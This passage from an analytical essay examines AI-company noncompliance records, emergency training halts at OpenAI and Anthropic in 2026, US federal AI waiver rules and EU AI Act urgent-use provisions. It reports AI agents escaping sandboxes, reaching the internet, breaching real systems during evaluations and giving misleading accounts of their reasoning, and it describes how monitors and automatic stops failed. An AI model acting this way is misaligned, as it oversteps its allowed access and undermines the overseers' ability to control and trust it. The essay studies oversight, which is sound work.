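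Anthropic also has a form for requesting an exception to the noncompliance policy itself. Such an exception changes how Anthropic handles a report and doesn't give permission to skip a safety test. For example, an investigator might ask for a different procedure because the usual one would reveal who made the report. A written request lets others check who approved the change and why. Nobody whose conduct the report concerns should approve the request.

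### The shortfalls Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic published the results of its first compliance review when it updated the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and said it had used the extra time to improve them. It had also been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests, and in some tests it might have got slightly better performance out of the model with standard techniques. The company judged that these lapses had posed at most a minimal risk.

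The three-day delay probably didn't matter much. The weaker tests are more worrying, because a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe, and this is harder to notice than a missed deadline. Anthropic replied that its models were far enough from the danger thresholds that the difference didn't matter. That is plausible for the models of 2024, but it wouldn't justify weaker tests of a model close to a threshold.

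Anthropic found these problems retrospectively. If the team had asked before the deadline for three more days, the delay would have been a small waiver with a reason and an end date. Because it didn't, the delay was a breach that somebody had to discover and explain later. The evaluations might have been the same either way, but only a request would have let someone refuse the extension.

Anthropic also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, and it lengthened the normal interval between evaluations from three months to six. This may have been sensible, since hurried tests can be worse than slightly late ones. But because of the change, fewer late evaluations after 2024 wouldn't show that the company had become more punctual. A compliance record, like a referral file, therefore needs to include the version of the rule that applied to each entry.

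In 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports on the model's safety tests. Because of a training error, the software that scored the model had access to its written reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasons, and the people who monitor the model rely on that reasoning to notice bad behaviour.

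Like the missing monitoring at OpenAI, this was a mistake, not an approved exception. Employees can report only the breaches they know about, so even a good reporting policy might not have caught the error. An automatic check on what the scoring software could read would have been more likely to catch it. Once somebody finds the mistake, the register should still list it as unauthorised, with the affected models and the date of the fix.

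### Who can check the records

Both companies keep more detailed records than they publish, which is reasonable when a record describes how to build a weapon or get around a safeguard. But outsiders therefore depend on the companies to report their own departures from policy.

| Record | Who sees it inside the company | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety advice on a release | Leadership, the board committee on request, and employees in summary | OpenAI's reasons for major releases, possibly with redactions |
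| Reports that OpenAI broke its framework | The people who investigate them | No promised publication |
| OpenAI's lowering of safeguards after a rival's release | Those who make the decision | A public acknowledgement and evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger |
| Formal reports under Anthropic's policy | The people who investigate them, and the board through quarterly updates | Shortfalls that Anthropic discloses |
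| Informal questions at Anthropic | The people involved | Nothing |

Anthropic's admission about the three days is a good sign, because a company that wanted to look perfect could have left it out. But it doesn't show how many other problems the company found. A yearly count would help, even without details. If Anthropic disclosed that it had received 12 formal reports, confirmed four and rejected six, with two still unresolved, the public would at least know how many cases to ask about.

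In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

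Apollo Research, one of the four, says that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to tell them that leadership ignored the SAG may decide against taking the risk. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally, and that it expects to give them more access over time.

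Access to Slack would help the assessors find problems that nobody has written up, but they could check release decisions with much less access. OpenAI could give them a list of every model it has released or used internally, with the SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision for each. The assessors could then ask about every model without a recommendation and every decision that went against one.

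## Emergency halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Some of the most costly safety decisions of 2026 were halts, in which OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training or testing their own models. A list of model releases would leave these out. Most were protective halts, because the normal procedure would have let the work continue.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The cybersecurity tests that led to this compromise had also led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

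Several overlapping halts followed.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools | Right after the incident | One workload at a time | New controls for each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the incident | After two weeks, at first on a smaller scale | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
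| Astra work below the strictest security standard | After 7 August | As each workload moved to a more secure environment | Meeting that standard |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's production safeguards would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That would be a good reason to keep customer products running, although OpenAI based this conclusion on tests it ran afterwards.

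Of the paused work, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Otherwise, the halt would have delayed some of the research OpenAI needed to make its models safe enough to continue.

The Astra halt was probably normal procedure rather than a use of emergency authority. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. For the two-week pause, OpenAI cites a general commitment to slow or stop work when it finds an unacceptable safety risk. Under that commitment, OpenAI itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable and when to restart.

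OpenAI's posts attribute all these decisions to "we", so an outsider can't check whether the person who ended a halt was also responsible for the project it was delaying. It is also unclear whether the largest run had begun before the halt. In August, OpenAI called it a planned run that was on hold, but in September the company said it had "restarted" the run.

### The pause after 20 September

In August, OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping work quickly. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This default is sensible because nobody has to prove that the danger is real before stopping.

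On 20 September, an agent that should have had no access to the live internet contacted a public chatbot during training. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this in less than 15 minutes. Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* says a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the automatic stop failed, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand.

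If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the team should have stopped the run well over an hour earlier. The acknowledgement showed that somebody had seen the alert, but someone still had to decide what to do. A monitoring system should therefore treat an acknowledged alert as unanswered until a person stops the run or records why it can continue.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause did not cover less capable models or any use without tools. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company's two conditions for resuming as confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more *red-teaming*, or attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

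OpenAI said its safety case for the training had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Once that assumption proved false, the safety case no longer supported continuing any run that relied on it, including runs where nothing had gone wrong yet.

Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had used teams of agents to attack its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

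The 11 days are counted from the incident on 20 September, but OpenAI wrote that it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. If it made that decision on 25 September, when it published its report, the wider pause lasted only six days.

It is also hard to tell how demanding the conditions were. OpenAI had promised to *perform* more red-teaming, which it could do whatever the results were. According to the statement quoted in The Tribune, the tests found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This leaves open whether agents could still get online by a difficult route, or by one the monitors would notice. A route the monitors would notice might be acceptable if an alert reliably stops the run, but on 20 September an alert did not stop the run.

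The public learned about the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

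Part of the halt has become a standing rule. OpenAI now keeps frontier training and most evaluations off the live internet until better safeguards justify wider access. Diario TI notes that the company doesn't specify which improvements would be enough. The rule is cautious, but without a stated test, OpenAI could relax it gradually and outsiders wouldn't know whether the safeguards had improved enough.

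### What Anthropic paused

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check its own tests. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for several weeks, while lower-risk training continued.

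According to a statement in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the training pauses gave Anthropic time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. By 31 August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for an updated monitoring tool.

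External evaluators had to commit to certain practices before resuming. Their tests must have no internet access by default, and they must verify this before each evaluation. The model's instructions must state which systems it may touch, and a monitor must end any run that goes outside that scope. An auditor could check these conditions much more easily than OpenAI's statement that "new safety and security requirements" were in place. But Anthropic's August post doesn't name who made the decisions or give each pause's start and end dates.

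Anthropic also restarted the work before it fully understood the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations.

The first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic discovered it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, which has since agreed to investigate independently. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

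This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic restarted too early. Its changes were mainly to containment, which should help whatever a model's reasons are, and its later tests found that the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were involved. A restart record should therefore state which safeguards the decision relies on, so that somebody reconsiders the decision if one of those safeguards turns out not to work.

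### When the companies promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may just let a less careful rival get ahead. But the size of Anthropic's lead does not affect whether a particular training environment is safe. The summer's pauses suggest that Anthropic still stops specific work when it finds a serious problem, even without a firm pledge.

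In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic could say this and still pause some of those models' training environments. Readers therefore learn little from a headline that a company has "paused" or "not paused" unless they also know which work stopped.

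### The committee that can stop an OpenAI release

At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release, as can management. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, explains that the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require the corporation to reduce risks, including by halting a release. The nonprofit still oversees the corporation. In safety and security decisions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

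The committee has used its authority to some extent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had "formally requested a delay" twice. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models too, and that there had been no pushback. This is decent evidence that management listens to the committee, but it doesn't show what would happen if management refused a request. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

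The committee's role in training is less clear. Not For Private Gain describes a right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't publicly defined which actions this covers. OpenAI has said the committee oversees its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but it isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

Even with clear authority, the committee could struggle to use it. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Kolter is also the only director of the nonprofit who doesn't sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be a good place to publish the dates of the two delays and the reasons for them.

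### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

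If the incident of 20 September had qualified under both laws and both had been in force, the New York report would have been due around 23 September, during the halt, and the California report by 5 October, four days after training resumed. New York's shorter deadline would at least have let a regulator ask questions before the restart.

The incident may not have qualified, though. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI also applies its framework for complying with the law mostly to released models, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight.

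Both deadlines apply to incidents, not halts. A company can file its report on time and restart the work the next day without showing the regulator its evidence that restarting is safe.

### Whether restarting needs a stronger record than stopping

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack best show why a stronger restart record is needed. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack followed within a week.

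The patch was good evidence that the server would work again, but weak evidence that the agents would stay within their limits. If someone had been required to write down why the evaluation was now safe, they might have noticed this. They might also have written something plausible and restarted the evaluation anyway, but a colleague could then have challenged their reasoning.

A serious doubt is enough to justify stopping a run, and the person who stops it may have only minutes to act. Restarting the run implies that the danger is gone or small enough to accept, and there is usually time to gather evidence for that. Requiring a full justification before a stop would have lengthened the two-hour delay on 20 September. The initial record can therefore list only the time, the work stopped, the alert and who stopped it, with the details added the next day.

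Restarts also need more scrutiny because the pressure to resume grows the longer a halt lasts. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, and Axios notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The main objection is that a demanding restart process could make people reluctant to stop. An engineer who expects a false alarm to delay her team by a week may talk herself into ignoring a warning. Anthropic has seen a related problem. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required every fixed environment to pass a new certification. It flagged more than 10% of the environments, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a long certification process would give reviewers a reason to dismiss flags.

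The restart record should therefore depend on what the halt uncovered. Suppose a company stops 100 runs a year and 95 of the alerts are false alarms. Giving every restart a 40-hour review would take 4,000 hours. If confirming a false alarm takes one hour and only the other five cases get the full review, the total falls to 295 hours. Someone outside the project should confirm the false alarms, because the team could otherwise avoid the full review by calling every alert false.

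A company that stops work over a confirmed problem should set the test for restarting at the same time, before anyone knows how the repairs will turn out. OpenAI did this in September, but its requirement for "additional red-teaming" needed a pass mark. For example, it could have required that 500 attempts to reach the internet after the final repairs all fail.

Even with no successes in 500 independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about seven of the roughly 1,200 agents in the July evaluation would get out. The restart record should state this remaining risk and explain why the monitoring and shutdown systems are good enough to deal with it.

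A decision to continue after a warning needs a similar record. The advice of 27 June let the evaluation continue, as did the restart of 7 July, but a rule covering only restarts would not have applied to the advice because nothing had stopped. The responders should have been required to record what they thought the activity was and what new evidence would change their minds.

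## Waivers from AI safeguards in the US federal government

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide for themselves which safety problems are serious enough to stop work. US federal agencies, by contrast, were under an outside rule that required them to have a set of safeguards in place for their most consequential uses of AI by 3 April 2026, or stop those uses, unless a senior official had granted a waiver. Hardly any agencies appear to have granted one, although many uses went without the safeguards in other ways.

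The rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage technology, issued it. The memo applies to nearly every federal agency, but it doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies don't have to follow its safeguards.

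### What makes a use high-impact

A use of AI is *high-impact* if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A tool that rates asylum seekers by risk probably meets this definition. Software that schedules their interviews probably doesn't, even though it affects the same people, because nobody decides an asylum case on the basis of the schedule.

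OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, decisions on benefits, and federal hiring. A use stays in the category even when a person oversees it. If Nevada's appeals tool belonged to a federal agency, it would fall under benefits decisions even though a referee signs every ruling.

An official could still argue that the referee bases her ruling on the hearing and uses the draft only for its wording. That may be true if she often rewrites drafts, but if she signs nearly all of them within minutes, the draft is in effect the basis of the ruling. The memo doesn't require agencies to measure how often staff depart from the AI's output, so two agencies with the same tool could classify it differently.

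For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- It tests the AI before deployment and plans how to reduce the risks.
- It completes an impact assessment, which someone who didn't develop the system reviews and an official signs to accept the risk.
- It monitors the AI for poor performance and harm.
- It trains the people who operate the AI.
- It provides human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
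- It gives affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
- It lets users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that couldn't meet these requirements had to "safely discontinue" the use.

### How an agency grants a waiver

Suppose a federal hospital uses AI to flag possible strokes on brain scans, and nobody has finished the independent review by the deadline. The agency's Chief AI Officer could waive that one requirement and leave the other safeguards in place. The waiver process has six steps.

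1. The officer consults other relevant officials and assesses the risks of this system in this hospital. A general assessment of medical AI isn't enough.
2. She finds in writing that one of two grounds applies. Either meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.
3. She makes the decision herself, because she can't delegate it.
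4. She adds the waiver to a central list and, within 30 days, reports its scope, justification and evidence to OMB.
5. The agency publishes a summary with the justification, as far as the law allows.
6. She certifies every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassesses it sooner if the system's conditions or context change significantly. She can revoke it at any time, which requires another report to OMB within 30 days.

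The second step is difficult because both grounds concern the effect of meeting the requirement, and reviewing the stroke detector wouldn't hurt anyone. The officer would have to argue that meeting the requirement on time means switching the detector off until the review is done, and that this would put patients at risk. That seems a fair argument for a stroke detector, but it wouldn't work for an agency that was merely late with the paperwork on a less urgent tool.

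These rules are strict about who may grant a waiver and what record it leaves, but weaker on how it ends. A waiver has no expiry date, and the memo doesn't specify what happens if the officer forgets the yearly certification. The officer who granted the waiver, or her successor, also certifies it. OMB learns of the waiver afterwards and has no stated power to approve it. Nobody has to record whether the missing safeguard would have prevented any harm. The EU's AI Act has a procedure for approving urgent use afterwards, but the memo doesn't.

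OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to count waivers even for AI uses that they may lawfully keep out of their public inventories. They must publish the number of these uses with at least one waived requirement and the number of waived requirements for each. If an agency has three such uses with one, one and five waived requirements, the public sees all three numbers. A single total of seven would not show that one use had five requirements waived.

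The Department of Defense must also report its waivers, but it doesn't have to submit an inventory. The public could learn that the department had granted ten waivers but not whether it had 20 high-impact uses or 2,000.

### Other ways to avoid the safeguards

An agency can also find that a use isn't high-impact, which exempts it from all seven practices, whereas a waiver covers only the practices it names. For the 15 listed categories, "an appropriate agency official" makes this finding and notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing. The official doesn't need a risk assessment of the specific system or the Chief AI Officer's agreement, although the Chief AI Officer can reverse the finding at any time.

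A pilot is exempt if its scale and duration are limited, though the memo doesn't define "limited". The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot and track it centrally. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must apply the safeguards where practicable.

Finally, the agency can retire the use or return it to development. If staff stop using the tool, the agency is doing what the memo requires, so this is hardly an exception. But if they keep testing it on real cases, the agency is running a pilot and needs a certificate.

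| Way out | Who decides | Practices lifted | What goes to OMB | What the 2025 guidance makes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer in person | Those named in the waiver | A report with evidence within 30 days | A summary and justification |
| Finding that a use isn't high-impact | An "appropriate" official | All seven | The finding, if OMB asks for it | A multiple-choice answer in the inventory |
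| Certified pilot | The Chief AI Officer | All that aren't practicable | An inventory entry | The use's stage and start date |
| Return to development, or retirement | Not specified | All seven, since the use has stopped | An inventory entry | The use's stage |

The memo is inconsistent about how agencies report the findings in the second row to OMB. The main text requires agencies to provide them on request, but the table of actions at the end requires agencies to report "determinations and waivers" directly. The memo also requires a public summary of each determination with its justification, and states that detailed instructions for these summaries will follow.

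The 2025 guidance contains those instructions only for waivers. Agencies must still mark each use as high-impact or not, but the guidance lists no inventory field for the reason. The memo still requires agencies to publish the findings, so an agency that follows only the guidance would not meet that requirement, perhaps without noticing.

The guidance also limits what the public learns about the safeguards. The inventory has nine questions about safeguards, but agencies must answer them only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that nearly 60% of uses with a known stage were pilots or still in development.

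### What the 2024 memo required

Under President Biden, a finding that the rules didn't cover a particular use of AI left almost the same record as a waiver. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, reserved these findings for the Chief AI Officer, who couldn't delegate them. The officer needed a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days and certify it every year. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) directed agencies to publish their full lists of active findings.

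The grounds for a waiver haven't changed. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, describes the "unacceptable impediment" ground as broader and more permissive than the Biden-era standard, but the 2024 memo contains the same words. The waiver rules are still nearly as strict, but the finding has become much easier to make.

The 2025 memo also dropped the useful option of extending the deadline. In 2024, an agency that couldn't meet the deadline could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. It had to explain the delay, describe how it was reducing the risks in the meantime, and submit a plan for meeting the requirements. Unlike a waiver, an extension needed approval from outside the agency and had a firm end date, because OMB would not renew it.

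An extension would have suited the hospital with the unfinished review. Under the 2025 memo, the hospital has to justify a waiver on one of the two grounds or switch the detector off. It may also be tempted to reclassify the detector or keep using it without a waiver.

### What agencies reported

Agencies posted their 2025 inventories later than planned, partly because of a government shutdown. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the total as 3,611 uses, up from about 2,133 in 2024. Brookings counts 445 of the 2025 uses (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, 351 uses (16.5%) had the corresponding Biden-era labels.

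High-impact uses are concentrated in a few departments. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reports in *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* that they make up 59% of the AI uses inventoried by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 36% of those at the Justice Department and 23% of those at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Given the size of each inventory, these shares imply that the three departments have roughly 385 of the 445 high-impact uses.

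The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), by contrast, marked only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. It had also removed the label from the few uses it flagged the year before, including a tool for analysing data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. FedScoop couldn't tell from the inventory whether HHS had misclassified anything, and the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

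After the April deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the inventories that some had just updated.

| Agency | Changes and gaps in its updated inventory |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answers to the safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others returned to development or retired |
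| Energy | Two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory reclassified as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A records management system reclassified as not high-impact; one deployed high-impact use still missing some requirements |
| State | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| Labor | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
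| NASA | One high-impact use, with its independent review unfinished |

DHS posted its update later. FedScoop reports that DHS moved a few uses from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The border agency gave no justification for one of these, a mobile identity tool for travellers.

These updates probably put the total a little below 445. EPA and the Energy Department removed three uses and DHS removed a few more, while Labor, which hadn't given risk levels before, added one. The total could have changed more, because HHS, Justice and several other departments hadn't posted updates when FedScoop did its survey.

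FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 compliance plans from autumn 2025. Most described a process for granting waivers, but none reported that the agency had approved one. Four agencies said they had found no use that needed a waiver.

In April, FedScoop found a waiver in use at the Energy Department, which it described as one of the only agencies to have one. The waiver lifts the requirement for an independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department marked the tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need a waiver. The laboratory may have followed the safeguards voluntarily, the tool may have lost its high-impact label after the officer signed the waiver, or somebody may have picked the wrong answer on a form. A published list of findings with dates would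 help to distinguish between these explanations.

Uses with unfinished safeguards and no waiver are more worrying. They are easy to look for by comparing the inventory, which works a bit like an event log, with the list of waivers, which works a bit like an exception register. Every deployed high-impact use with an unfinished practice should have a matching waiver. EPA had not finished the safeguards for its remaining use, and FedScoop mentions no waiver for it. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

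There may be many more such cases. Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. But a blank field doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, and agencies had filed most of these inventories before the April deadline.

Immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, to identify people in May 2025, according to FedScoop. In early 2026, MeriTalk reported that the app's impact assessment and independent evaluation were still in progress and that DHS hadn't yet developed an appropriate fail-safe. DHS hadn't missed the deadline, because it had until 3 April to finish the work, grant a waiver or stop using the app.

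### Whether strict records drive agencies to easier ways out

Officials who can write a note to a colleague instead of publishing a justification will be tempted to do so. If many do, strict waiver rules could leave the public with less information than looser ones. The data are consistent with this. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-impact status, far more than the number of known waivers. EPA and the Energy Department then reclassified three more around the deadline.

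The fall in the high-impact share from 16.5% to 12.3% is partly due to NASA, though, whose inventory grew from 18 uses to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports NASA's explanation that it had started to include research uses it hadn't reported before. Without NASA, the share fell from about 16% to 14%. Agencies also kept the label on 85% of the matched uses that had it in 2024, and added it to eight others. If many agencies were trying to escape the rules, more of these uses should have lost the label.

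Some of the downgrades also look correct. A laboratory that uses Copilot, a general office assistant, to summarise emails probably isn't basing decisions about anyone's rights on it. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision. Brookings notes that the 2024 reporting rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is a broader test. Some uses may therefore have lost the label because the rule became narrower.

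Other downgrades are harder to accept. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses include machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. If the software ranks a threat near the bottom of a long list, an agent may read it too late or not at all. Only the agent's decisions are recorded, even though the ranking determines which threats get attention first.

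The lack of waivers has innocent explanations too. Some agencies may have completed all the safeguards. Others may have read the two grounds for a waiver strictly and concluded that being late wasn't one of them. The National Archives lets its Chief AI Officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the standards, as the memo requires when there is no waiver.

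Even if agencies prefer reclassification for selfish reasons, avoiding a record may not be the main one. Reclassifying a use removes the work of all seven practices, while a waiver removes only the work of the practices it covers. An official who wanted to save effort would choose reclassification even if both required the same forms.

Researchers could try to separate these motives by comparing 2025 with 2024, when both routes left a similar record. If agencies exempted about the same share of the presumed uses in both years, lighter paperwork is probably not the cause. If the share rose sharply, lighter paperwork might be the cause, although researchers would have to allow for the change in the rule. A rise wouldn't necessarily be bad. Under the 2024 rules, an official might have left an overcautious label in place because correcting it took too much paperwork.

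Another test would compare how often agencies reclassify uses that had all their safeguards before the deadline with how often they reclassify uses that didn't. Suppose 60 uses had all their safeguards and 40 didn't. If agencies reclassify one of the 60 and eight of the 40, the rates are under 2% and 20%, which suggests that they are avoiding the work of adding safeguards. If they reclassify 12 of the 60 and eight of the 40, both rates are 20%, and the changes are more likely to be honest corrections. This test needs a copy of each inventory from before the deadline, so agencies should keep old versions online when they post updates.

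The lighter record probably makes reclassification more attractive, but nobody has shown that it caused a particular downgrade. OMB could reduce the temptation without waiting for proof by requiring a published reason and a named decision-maker for every finding, as it does for waivers. This wouldn't take much work, since even a full day for each of the 32 downgrades would have added only 32 working days across the whole government.

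Written reasons for individual systems will matter more if agencies start to exempt whole types of use. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is likely not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under OMB's memo, AI used for hiring and pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* describes the assessments in it as OPM's own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and leaves the final determination to each agency.

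OPM's advice could save agencies from repeating the same analysis, but it can't reflect how a particular office uses its tool. If a tool ranks 500 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 20, its ranking has in effect eliminated the other 480, even if the office describes the tool as support. An agency that relies on OPM's view should record how many applications its recruiters read and how often they choose someone the tool ranked low.

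## Urgent use before authorisation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) sometimes lets police use an AI system first and ask for permission afterwards. Article 5 allows this for live face recognition in public, and Article 46 allows it for high-risk systems that haven't finished their pre-market checks. In the US, an agency that can't meet a safeguard has to get its waiver before the deadline.

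### When police may search first

Article 5 bans police from using *real-time remote biometric identification* in publicly accessible spaces, with some exceptions. The term means identifying people at a distance, as they pass, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The exceptions cover three purposes:

- finding missing people, or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
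- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

The Act doesn't itself give police this power. A country must first pass its own law, which can be stricter. The police must also have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it later, but Article 5 has no such exception for the assessment, so a force has to complete it before an emergency arises.

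Normally, a court or an independent authority with binding powers must approve each search in advance. It must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the duration, area and targets needed. In a justified emergency, the police may start without approval if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

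Under Recital 35 of the Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, police can use the urgency exception only when it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval first, and they must explain why they couldn't ask earlier. But if a city's court has no judge on call at weekends, the police might meet this test every Saturday, and a government could then make the exception routine by understaffing the court.

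The police must request authorisation within 24 hours, but the Act sets no deadline for the court's answer and doesn't require the police to pause the search while they wait. Unless national law adds a deadline, the search continues by default if the court doesn't answer.

### A search for a missing child

Suppose seven-year-old Mila disappears from a railway station on a Saturday, in a country that allows these searches. The case is invented.

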